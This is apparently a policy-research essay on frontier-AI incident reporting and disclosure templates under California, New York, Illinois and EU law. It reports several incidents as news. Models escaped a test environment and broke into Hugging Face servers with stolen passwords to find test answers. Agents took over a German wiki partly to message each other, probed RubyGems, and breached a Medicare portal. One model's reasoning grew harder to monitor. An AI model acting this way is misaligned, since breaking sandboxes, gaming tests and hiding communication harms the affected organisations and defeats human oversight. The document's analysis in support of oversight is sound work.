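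### Who asked for the cuts

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". As with the EU drafters' notes of December 2024, this is strong evidence that lobbying caused the cuts as a whole, though it doesn't say who obtained each one. The letters help with that. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations had sent a detailed list of requests in July:

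| Request in July | Result in September |
|---|---|
| Stop asking for "specific detail" in the framework | Met |
| Accept existing model cards and high-level summaries as release reports | Met |
| Merge overlapping definitions of danger | Met |
| Stop the attorney general from changing who the law covers | Met |
| Protect contractors who report dangers, but don't call them employees | Contractors lost the protection altogether |
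| Punish false statements only if they are intentional | Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt |
| Allow more flexibility than 15 days for incidents | Deadline kept, but developers can amend a report |
| Cover models by risk, not by the developer's size | Refused |
| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation | Refused |
| Allow more reasons for blacking out text | Refused |
| Exclude incidents with models that others have modified | Refused |

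The associations got most of what they wanted on the level of detail, and thanked Wiener for those changes in September, but they did worse on enforcement. The legislature cut protections for contractors further than the associations had asked. Their letter had suggested a new term, "covered person", that would still have protected contractors. The committee noted that the bill no longer protected outside testers and auditors who reported a danger. This matters more now that the audits have also been cut.

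The associations wrote their July letters about a version of the bill that had no audits, so those letters can't explain why the audits were lost. But in August BSA, a software industry association, objected that the bill relied on outside audits "prematurely" and that its incident rules were vague and unworkable. A year later BSA's members included Microsoft and OpenAI. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote to Newsom on 12 August and asked him to veto the bill if it reached him unchanged. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, which made another veto a credible threat, so Wiener had reason to compromise even with groups that could not win a vote in the legislature.

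During their consultation, the experts had also heard a reasonable objection to the audits, that the market for AI auditors was immature and lacked agreed standards. In July the committee responded by delaying the requirement until 2030. That would have given the market more than four years to develop, so dropping the audits went well beyond what the objection required.

The Chamber's coalition opposed any test based on company size, so industry pressure doesn't easily explain the higher revenue threshold. The coalition cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof that small companies can build risky models. Developers below the threshold had an interest in raising it, but nobody asked for $500 million in the letters the committee printed.

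Anthropic supported the September version. In its letter, the company said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did and stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. Watts and Zimmerman's work on accounting would predict this behaviour from a company that already reports a good deal.

Supporters of the stricter text had little time to defend it. The amended bill is dated 5 September. The committee heard it on the 11th and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate gave final approval on the 13th by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)).

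### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than California's in June 2025. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its list of incidents included the theft or accidental release of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and critical failures of its controls, according to the National Law Review.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law (Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). She objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The theft of model weights now counts as an incident only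 if it results in death or injury. The top fine for a first violation fell by 90%, to $1 million (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026)). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

Hochul's objection explains the clearer definitions better than the lower fines, because cutting a fine from $10 million to $1 million doesn't make the law more specific. Pressure from developers is therefore plausible, but we can't tell from her stated reason who, if anyone, persuaded her.

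One change in New York's RAISE Act resembles a request that California had refused. If someone else has modified a model, its original developer may state the limits of what it knows in an incident report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is a sensible compromise because the state still learns of the incident, and the developer doesn't have to guess at facts that only another company has.

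Sources on New York's RAISE Act describe different versions of the bill, so researchers must check which version each one used. The California committee's July analysis called outside audits the most significant difference between RAISE and SB 53, but it linked to an amended print of the bill rather than the final text. When Hochul signed the bill, Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* still listed a yearly audit among the developer's duties. The law now has no audit requirement. The audit's removal should count as a concession Hochul obtained only if the bill's prints show that the requirement was still in the bill in December.

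### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the other two laws do (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). It also requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, two years earlier than California's abandoned plan would have. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

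A requirement that one legislature drops can therefore return in another within a year, so California's final text may not be the most that developers will ever have to accept. In August 2026 BSA warned that a new California bill, SB 813, could make even voluntary audits "a de facto expectation", and recommended impact assessments and risk management programmes instead. Companies can usually carry those out themselves, so they would not replace an outside check.

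### Why one state's template spreads

Once a developer has built its reporting around one state's law, complying with a different law in another state costs it more money. In a hypothetical case where each state with different rules adds $500,000 a year, twenty such states would add $10 million a year, while twenty that copied the first law would add very little. The developer would therefore want the next state to copy the first law even if the alternative were no stricter.

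In the terms of Sutton's model, lobbying also costs less because the text already exists, and it is more likely to succeed because companies can point to a large state where the law is already working. Newsom encouraged this when he called SB 53 a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). But groups that want an additional field have to win it again in each legislature.

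A shared template lets developers spend more on testing and less on reformatting, and it makes companies easier for readers to compare. States gain little from having different versions of the published documents, since anyone in New York can read a framework that a developer publishes for California.

Only the state that receives a confidential report learns what it contains. New York's earlier, wider definition of an incident would have made developers tell the state about thefts of model weights that California's law doesn't require them to report, but New York replaced it with California's narrower one. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Other states could then see what the state with the strictest rules collects,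 but sharing wouldn't supply reports that no state requires.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added a register, and Illinois added audits, so the weakest version has not become the norm in every respect. Stricter rules can spread for the same reason as weaker ones, since a developer that has already paid for an Illinois audit could send the results to other states at little extra cost. Reporting fields that no state has yet adopted are at greater risk, because the first state to propose one will face the objection that it is breaking up a common system.

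### What federal rules would change

Both states allow for a federal incident-reporting form to replace their own. California's emergency office may accept federal rules, or even a guidance document, if the reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, according to the text at Counsel Stack. New York's office may also approve federal alternatives. A developer might then report to the federal government instead of the state, so state officials would need an agreement to see the reports.

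None of the three main bills before Congress in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If one passed unchanged, Illinois could keep its audits and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, even where federal rules required less.

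## Testing whether a template asks for what matters to safety

Comparing drafts shows what a template has lost, but some fields were never much use. California's narrower definition of an incident matters because the state may not learn that a model was stolen until somebody gets hurt. Rounding training compute figures may matter much less. A reader can judge how serious a loss is by starting with the decisions a regulator has to make and working out which fields those decisions require.

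### From decisions to facts

A regulator might leave a model alone, delay its release, restrict its use or investigate its developer, though few regulators can do all four. The AI Office can request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*) and can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Developers don't need the Office's permission to release a model, so if the Office does nothing, the release goes ahead. Under SB 53, California can impose fines but can't stop a release.

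The next step is to list the facts that would change each decision. This is best done before reading the template, because a reader who starts with the template tends to find a use for whatever is in it.

| Decision | A fact that could change it | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | Testers tried hard to draw out dangerous abilities and found none | Evaluation results |
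| Delay the release | The safety argument depends on a test that is still running | Evaluation results, if they arrive before release |
| Restrict the use | Safeguards often fail when the model has internet access | Safeguard tests for each way of using the model |
| Investigate | A model got out of its test environment | Incident reports |

Drafters can check that a fact belongs on the list by writing down two realistic answers that would lead to different decisions. If a regulator investigates whenever more than 1% of attacks get past a model's safeguards, answers of 0.2% and 4% would lead to different decisions, but 0.2% and 0.3% would not. The field needs to be precise enough to separate 0.2% from 4%, and more precision would only add work.

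### Six questions about each field

Once the facts are on paper, look for a field that obtains each one and ask:

1. Does the template require the fact?
2. Does it require a specific answer? "We tested the model thoroughly" is not one.
3. Can a reader compare the answer with other developers' answers?
4. Can anyone check it without taking the developer's word?
5. Does it arrive before the decision?
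6. Does it reach someone who can act on it?

The last question is easy to forget. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

Adding the six answers into a single score would be a mistake, because the other five questions hardly matter if the template doesn't require the fact. Poor comparability is a less serious flaw, since an official can still judge one developer's answer on its own.

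The table applies the test to California's SB 53 and to the EU's three documents: the Model Documentation Form, the Model Report and the Commission's template for incident reports. The ratings are judgements, and another reader might reasonably set some of them a step higher or lower. A dash means an earlier answer makes the question pointless.

| Item | Template | Required? | Specific? | Comparable? | Checkable? | In time? | Reaches someone who can act? |
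|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| | California | No | – | – | – | – | – |
| Dangerous capabilities, with testing effort | EU | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| | California | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Safeguards, with failure rate | EU | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| | California | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
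| Models used only inside the company | EU | Unclear | – | – | – | – | – |
| | California | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Serious incidents | EU | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| | California | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

Some ratings have the same explanation throughout. Reports on a model's dangers arrive around the time of release, early enough to restrict the model but too late to delay it. California gets "partly" on the last question because it can fine developers but can't restrict their models. It gets "no" on checking because its template gives officials nothing to test an answer against. However, the law protects employees who disclose safety concerns (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2025), so a whistleblower might expose a false answer.

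#### Training compute

The EU form's figure is specific and partly checkable, but counting methods differ and the AI Office has to request it.

Even an exact figure for training compute would support few decisions. Officials can use it to decide which models to examine more closely, but nobody could justify restricting a model because it took 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train rather than 2.4 × 10²⁵.

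In November 2026 an open letter to EU leaders pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. It called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. California uses training compute to decide which developers its law covers, but its reporting template has no field for that figure.

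#### Dangerous-capability results

A model's score on a test depends partly on how hard the testers worked to get its best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt. A tester who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing it succeed at least once. A report that the model "failed" therefore means little without the number of attempts.

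Refusals cause a similar problem. In an invented test of 100 tasks, a model solves 30, fails 30 and refuses to try the other 40. Its score depends on how the developer counts the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% |
| Leave them out | 50% |
| Count them as successes | 70% |

If the developer's danger threshold is 60%, the rule for counting refusals alone determines whether the model crosses it. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. This is the cautious choice because it risks overstating what the model can do to avoid missing a dangerous ability.

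An official could judge a result properly if the field required:

- the number of tasks the model solved, failed and refused;
- the attempts, tools and computation it had for each task;
- the hours that skilled people spent trying to raise the score, and whether it was still rising when they stopped;
- the safeguards that were switched on during the test;
- the results of skilled humans on the same tasks.

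The Model Report partly achieves this because it must include all relevant results, but it has no common unit for effort. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that companies also define their own risk levels and that the Code accepts estimates of risk in words as well as numbers. Two developers can therefore both call a risk "acceptable" and mean different things. In California, large developers publish only summaries of their assessments, and these summaries might contain nothing on the list above.

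#### Safeguards and how often they fail

A safeguard that stops 99.5% of attacks sounds strong, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a safeguard fails on 0.5% of attempts (*p*), the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds (P) is about 63%. A real attacker also learns from each failed attempt, so the true chance could be higher. Even if none of 100 test attacks succeeds, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A useful field would therefore require the number of attempts and the attackers' skill as well as the failure rate.

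Neither template prescribes such a rate. A careful developer will probably include some measurements in the Model Report, since the report has to compare the risk with and without safeguards. California's published framework describes a developer's policy for applying safeguards, not the results.

Other industries have gone further by setting limits on failure rates. AI Frontiers cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. It also concedes that regulators would struggle to set such limits for AI while methods of managing the risks are so new. Collecting failure rates now would give regulators a basis for limits later.

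#### Models used only inside the company

California does better only on this item, because large developers send the state confidential summaries, though these may contain little detail and officials can't easily check them.

In Europe, it is uncertain whether developers must report on models they use only internally. AI Frontiers wrote in July 2025 that models used only for a company's own research fall outside the Code, because the AI Act regulates models on the EU market. The Commission has since told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases publicly. But even if the Act covers these models, the Model Report is due at release, so it is unclear when officials would receive one for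 a model that stays in-house.

### Serious incidents and the Hugging Face case

The EU's requirements for incident reports are fairly specific. Developers must record which facts are still missing and send updates every four weeks, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The weak point is the definition of a serious incident, which determines whether a developer has to report anything.

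The problem became apparent after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment. The models used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to get into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Faegre Drinker explains that they were looking for the answers to a security test. OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

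#### Was it the right kind of harm?

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
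- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. The Commission's 2025 draft guidance was little help because, as Freshfields points out, it covered high-risk systems, not the separate duty for general-purpose models.

Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face hack. They note that the Commission has said elsewhere that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that its guidance isn't binding. The Code, which OpenAI signed, requires reports of serious breaches. A signatory that didn't report them would find it harder to use the Code as evidence of compliance, even if the Act's own definition doesn't cover them.

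*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, October 2026) argues that the hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite it for their doubts about the definition, so even close readers disagree about how much the Act requires.

#### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

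Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the hack probably fell outside the reporting duty, because the evaluation was internal and the duty applies to developers of models already on the market. The Commission's statement about the whole lifecycle suggests the opposite. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing, since the Act is product legislation built around a product's entry into the market.

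It is also unclear whether both models were unreleased. Faegre Drinker describes only one of the two as unreleased, while MLex refers to unreleased models in the plural. If a model already on the market took part, regulators have a stronger argument that the duty applied. They couldn't use that argument if the next escape involved only a research model.

#### Smaller incidents

Two other OpenAI cases show how quickly the duty becomes doubtful once the harm is smaller:

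| Event in 2026 | Known harm | Formal report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Models broke into Hugging Face's servers | A confirmed break-in | Yes |
| Agents took over a dormant German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to message each other | None demonstrated | Accounts conflict |
| Agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, in May | Disputed | No, as of 18 September |

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed in early September that a report on the wiki had arrived, but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the case. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw on RubyGems. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected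 public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly.

Outside researchers uncovered both cases. A better definition would not have helped until OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing, so developers need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points to three measures in the Code that mention "near misses", a term missing from the Act. Developers must consider near misses when they look for risks and when they decide whether to reassess their safety framework or update a Model Report. But the commitment on reporting covers only serious incidents, so a developer can learn from a near miss without reporting it directly to the AI Office.

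California's definition is narrower still. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it, and that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. The 72-hour reporting deadline in those two states doesn't apply to events that fall outside the definition.

### Why follow-up questions matter

A vague field can still be useful if an official can ask what the answer means. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, both handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question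 was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

In November the Commission sent both companies follow-up questions. Uuk's newsletter reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. The answers could lead directly to a decision to restrict or investigate, and the Commission could ask for them without amending a form. Developers have a reason to answer fully, because the Commission can fine them for supplying incomplete information. The answers aren't public, so it is too early to say how much officials have learned.

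State officials are in a weaker position. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, observes that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. If a developer has deleted the logs from a failed test, officials won't get a good answer about it, even if they ask a very good follow-up question.

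Follow-up also takes staff, and the AI Office's enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* explains that the unit has mainly used informal dialogue with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue fails. Mätzler adds that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. A small team can question a few developers closely, but it needs specific and comparable template fields to decide which ones.

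### Proposals for fuller reporting

Martino Lena's November 2026 proposal deals with the judgements behind a safety claim. The AI Office would publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make a choice that science alone can't settle. Developers would record what they chose at each point and the principles behind it, but the Office would not tell them what to choose.

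She gives three examples. OpenAI's rule on refusals was a choice about which kind of error to risk. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra after finding that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic withheld early access to its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a few days later committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. She accepts that all three decisions may be defensible, but objects that nothing obliges developers to present them as decisions, so outsiders have nothing to challenge.

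Of the six questions, the taxonomy would help most with those about whether answers are specific and comparable. An official could see that four developers count refusals as successes and a fifth counts them as failures, and ask the fifth why. It would help less with checking the answers, since a company can give a respectable reason for a choice it made to save time. Adding the raw numbers would make the disclosure more useful, because an official could then see whether a different choice would have changed the result.

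Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report incidents that happen before a model reaches the market. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified ones. Clarifying this would close a larger gap than any rewording of the existing fields, because the most demanding tests of a model take place before its release.

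US federal officials have begun to ask developers to disclose more. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that it had put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

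"Immediately" is a strict deadline, but much depends on which events the process will cover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals had different and sometimes conflicting goals, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed which designs suit which purpose. For example, a system meant to help companies learn from near misses needs many frank reports, so officials may have to promise not to use them to impose fines, which they can't do if the system is meant to punish negligence.

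### Objections to asking for more

Detailed answers can be dangerous. A full account of a biological test could help someone build a weapon, and an incident report may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Sending the details to a regulator in confidence reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because government systems can be breached, as Australia's Medicare portal was. One option is to restrict access more tightly for more dangerous material. Developers could publish their conclusions, send officials the numbers, and let a few officials inspect the most hazardous material on the company's premises. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, which would make such inspections easier. But independent researchers can't check what only officials have seen.

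The work involved is a stronger objection to a field on near misses than to most other fields. If each of ten developers reported 1,000 odd events a month and an official spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a month. That is the work of about 31 full-time staff, nearly the AI Office's entire enforcement unit. Developers would also have to write all those reports. The field would take less work if it required monthly totals for each kind of event and a full account of only the worst few. Officials could then spot a sudden rise and ask about it.

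Fields also go out of date. According to AI Frontiers, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered all the most advanced models in July 2025, but the publication expected that the threshold might have to change. Monitoring a model's written reasoning looked like a promising safeguard until developers began to report that it was becoming less reliable. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about this loss of reliability.

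A regulator could give each field a review date and record which decisions the field's answers have informed. Without that record, developers could use the review to remove the fields they like least by calling them obsolete. An unused field may still be worth keeping, though, since a field on escaped models might go unused for years and then suddenly matter a great deal.

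## Telling a substantive report from boilerplate

A company can fill in every field of a demanding template and still tell the reader almost nothing. For example, any AI developer could answer a question about safeguards with "We apply appropriate safeguards." Text so general that it could appear unchanged in another company's report is called boilerplate. Accounting researchers have spent years measuring it in an annual filing required of US listed companies.

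### Risk factors in annual reports

In 2005 the SEC told companies to add a section on their main risks to their annual reports. Companies don't have to estimate how likely a risk is or what it would cost. Critics expected long, vague lists, and some companies wrote them. In its 2009 report, the gunmaker Remington warned of "weather and other Acts of God", according to *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013).

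Campbell and colleagues nevertheless found the section informative on average. Their software counted uses of more than 300 words and phrases linked to risk in 9,076 reports for the financial years 2005 to 2008, and sorted them into groups such as financial, tax and legal risk. Companies facing more of one kind of risk gave it a larger share of the section.

The researchers then estimated how much risk language to expect in each report, given the company's characteristics, and looked at the reports that contained more. Share prices tended to fall when those reports came out and were more volatile over the following year, which suggests that investors had learned something from the text.

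Counting risk words can't distinguish a vague warning from a precise one. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, therefore measured how specific the wording was:

S = E / W

A section's score is the number of names (of people, places and organisations), sums of money, percentages, dates and times in it, divided by its total number of words. In one example, a company writes "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", which has two names in nine words and scores 0.22. If the company wrote only that one of its regions depends on one supplier, the score would be zero.

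Across 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, the risk section had an average specificity score of 0.054, lower than the rest of the report. Share prices moved more when the risk section was more specific, but the effect was small. A one-standard-deviation rise in the score went with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, compared with an average three-day movement of 4%.

One explanation might be that companies that write specifically also have more volatile share prices. To test this, Hope and colleagues gave each company's reports from 2001 to 2004, which didn't yet have a risk section, the specificity score of its 2006 risk section. The effect disappeared, which makes that explanation less likely.

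The study also examined 627 forecasts by Morgan Stanley analysts, who estimate what a share would be worth if things go well and if they go badly. A wider gap between the two estimates should predict a bigger surprise over the next year, but it did so reliably only for companies with highly specific risk sections.

#### Longer and less useful

Other research is less encouraging. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) examined 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013 and found that the median length rose from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, while the text became more repetitive, more generic and less specific. Of the 150 topics their software identified, three accounted for virtually all of the growth: fair value, internal controls and risk factors. Regulators had introduced new requirements on all three.

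Companies for which a requirement was less relevant also wrote more about it, often in generic language. Any template with the same questions for very different developers carries this risk. But Dyer and colleagues measured wording and did not test whether readers found it useful. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any one of their findings.

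Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, compared how informative companies' risk disclosures were before and after the financial crisis. Share, option and bond prices reacted to unexpected risk disclosures in 2006–2008, but much less in 2009–2014. The link between the disclosures and a company's later risk of bankruptcy also weakened. The decline came mainly from newly added risk factors, so repetition of old text doesn't explain it.

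These results are compatible. Campbell and colleagues' data end in 2008, and Beatty and colleagues confirm the earlier findings for that period. Hope and colleagues mostly compare companies with each other, so a specific report could remain more useful than a vague one even while the average report got worse.

#### Why companies write long, vague lists

The law gives companies a reason to list every risk. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that the required risk factor section may count as a legal warning that protects a company's forecasts from lawsuits. A long list can therefore be useful to a company even if investors ignore it.

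But the threat of a lawsuit can also improve a report. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) found that when risk disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated the wording more and wrote more readably. The gap closed after the SEC made disclosure compulsory. Vague text can also be expensive. Credit Suisse paid $70 million in 2011 to settle a case in which investors had cited the SEC's criticisms of its annual report, including the risk section.

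### Four checks for an AI report

The accounting studies suggest four questions to ask about a passage in a developer's safety framework or model report. A reader needs to ask all four, because a passage with no substance can fairly easily satisfy any one of them.

#### Could a rival have filed it?

The simplest test is to replace the developer's name with a competitor's and see whether anything becomes false. An SEC official did something similar when he reviewed the 2009 report of Eagle Materials, a building materials company. He called its warning about the value of its pension assets "too broad and generic" and asked why the risk would be unique to the company.

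Some sentences should match across reports, however. The EU Code gives every signatory ten days to report a death, so identical wording on that point does not show that a report is boilerplate. It is more useful to check, as Campbell and colleagues did, whether a report's emphasis matches the model's risks. A developer whose model is unusually good at hacking should have more to say about hacking than one whose model is poor at it.

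#### Does it contain names and figures?

Take two invented passages:

- **Developer A:** "We test our models rigorously for dangerous capabilities and apply appropriate safeguards before release."
- **Developer B:** "In March 2026, Model B solved 31% of 120 lab-planning tasks, up from 12% for Model A in September 2025."

Developer A's passage scores zero on Hope and colleagues' measure. Developer B's scores 0.20 because it has two dates and two percentages in 20 words. The measure doesn't count the model names or the number of tasks because its categories suit company accounts. Counting those three items would raise the score to 0.35, so a study of AI reports would need its own list of categories.

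A passage can score high for specificity and still be useless. "Our safety team met in London on 4, 11 and 18 May" is specific, but none of its details would change a decision. When Hope and colleagues asked 94 students to rate how specific some risk sections were, the correlation between their ratings and the software's was only 0.51. Software can help to find vague passages, but a person who knows what the regulator has to decide should read the rest.

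Figures also seem to matter more than names. In the accounting data, money and dates had the clearest link with price movements, while the link for names was not statistically significant. But a missing name can still matter. In 2015, investors sued the furniture retailer Wayfair because its risk section hadn't named a competitor, Overstock.

#### Did it change when the model changed?

Economists at Harvard and the University of Illinois at Chicago found that changes in the wording of annual reports strongly predicted later share prices, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018). Investors hardly reacted when the reports came out, which suggests many had missed the changes. A researcher can avoid missing similar changes by using software to compare a developer's latest report with the previous one.

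The reader then has to compare the differences with changes in the model itself. Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and its predecessor solved 20%, but the section on safeguards against hacking is the same word for word. Either the old safeguards were already strong enough or nobody has reconsidered them. If they were strong enough, the report should give the evidence. New wording doesn't prove that anyone has reconsidered the subject, though, as Beatty and colleagues' findings on new risk factors show.

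#### Did it mention the problem before the news did?

A useful report contains bad news that readers don't already know. US companies that updated the risk factors in their quarterly reports had significantly lower share returns around the filing date, according to *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*. Investors seem to have learned the bad news partly from the updates.

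An AI incident report should give the dates when the developer found out, when it told officials and when the public heard. Without the first date, a reader can't tell whether the company hid the problem or hadn't noticed it. Any warning in a report also has to be specific enough to turn out wrong, because a list of 50 possible disasters will cover nearly any accident.

#### Trying the checks on OpenAI and Anthropic

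Some of the two companies' 2026 disclosures do well on these checks. Anthropic's account of the visa applications its model submitted by mistake gives a number, names a department and identifies a cause, and no rival could have filed it unchanged. It will pass the third check if Anthropic's later reports explain how the company now keeps practice forms separate from real ones.

OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. This detail is also specific, because it helps a reader interpret the score. When the next model arrives, a reader can apply the third check by seeing whether OpenAI has kept the rule and, if not, how much the change affects the result.

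OpenAI's record on the fourth check is worse. Outside researchers uncovered its agents' activity on the German wiki and on RubyGems. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before it told Australia's government.

### What developers have filed

The training data summary that the EU requires developers to publish is one of the few documents anyone can assess, and the early results are poor. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only brief information or none at all. A brief summary is harder to judge than a missing one, because the template allows narrative answers and a short one may comply.

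Safety reporting is harder to assess. The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and are implementing it, and that the AI Office has received information from developers since 2025. From this, outsiders can learn that the documents exist but can't judge how good they are.

Developers also describe their own compliance. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, just before the AI Office's powers took effect, OpenAI outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency aligned with the Code. Outsiders can check such statements against later events. But the company chooses which practices to describe, and matching a heading in the Code doesn't show that a practice works.

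Under the Code's rules on responsibility, a developer could easily match the headings without reporting anything specific. Developers must assign four roles in managing systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the arrangement in their safety frameworks. A developer could write that its board oversees risk, its managers own it, its safety staff support and monitor it, and its auditors provide assurance. That would cover all four roles, but any competitor could write the same sentence. In a substantive report, the developer would state who can stop a release, whom that person reports to, and whether they have ever stopped one.

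The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offers a detailed checklist for assigning these roles. The checklist should help careful developers avoid gaps, but others could paraphrase it, and Dyer and colleagues' findings suggest that some will. An official who receives several frameworks that closely follow the checklist should look at how they differ.

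### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Article 91 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to demand documents and information. If a company ignores a simple request, the Commission can send another, and can then fine the company if it still doesn't respond.

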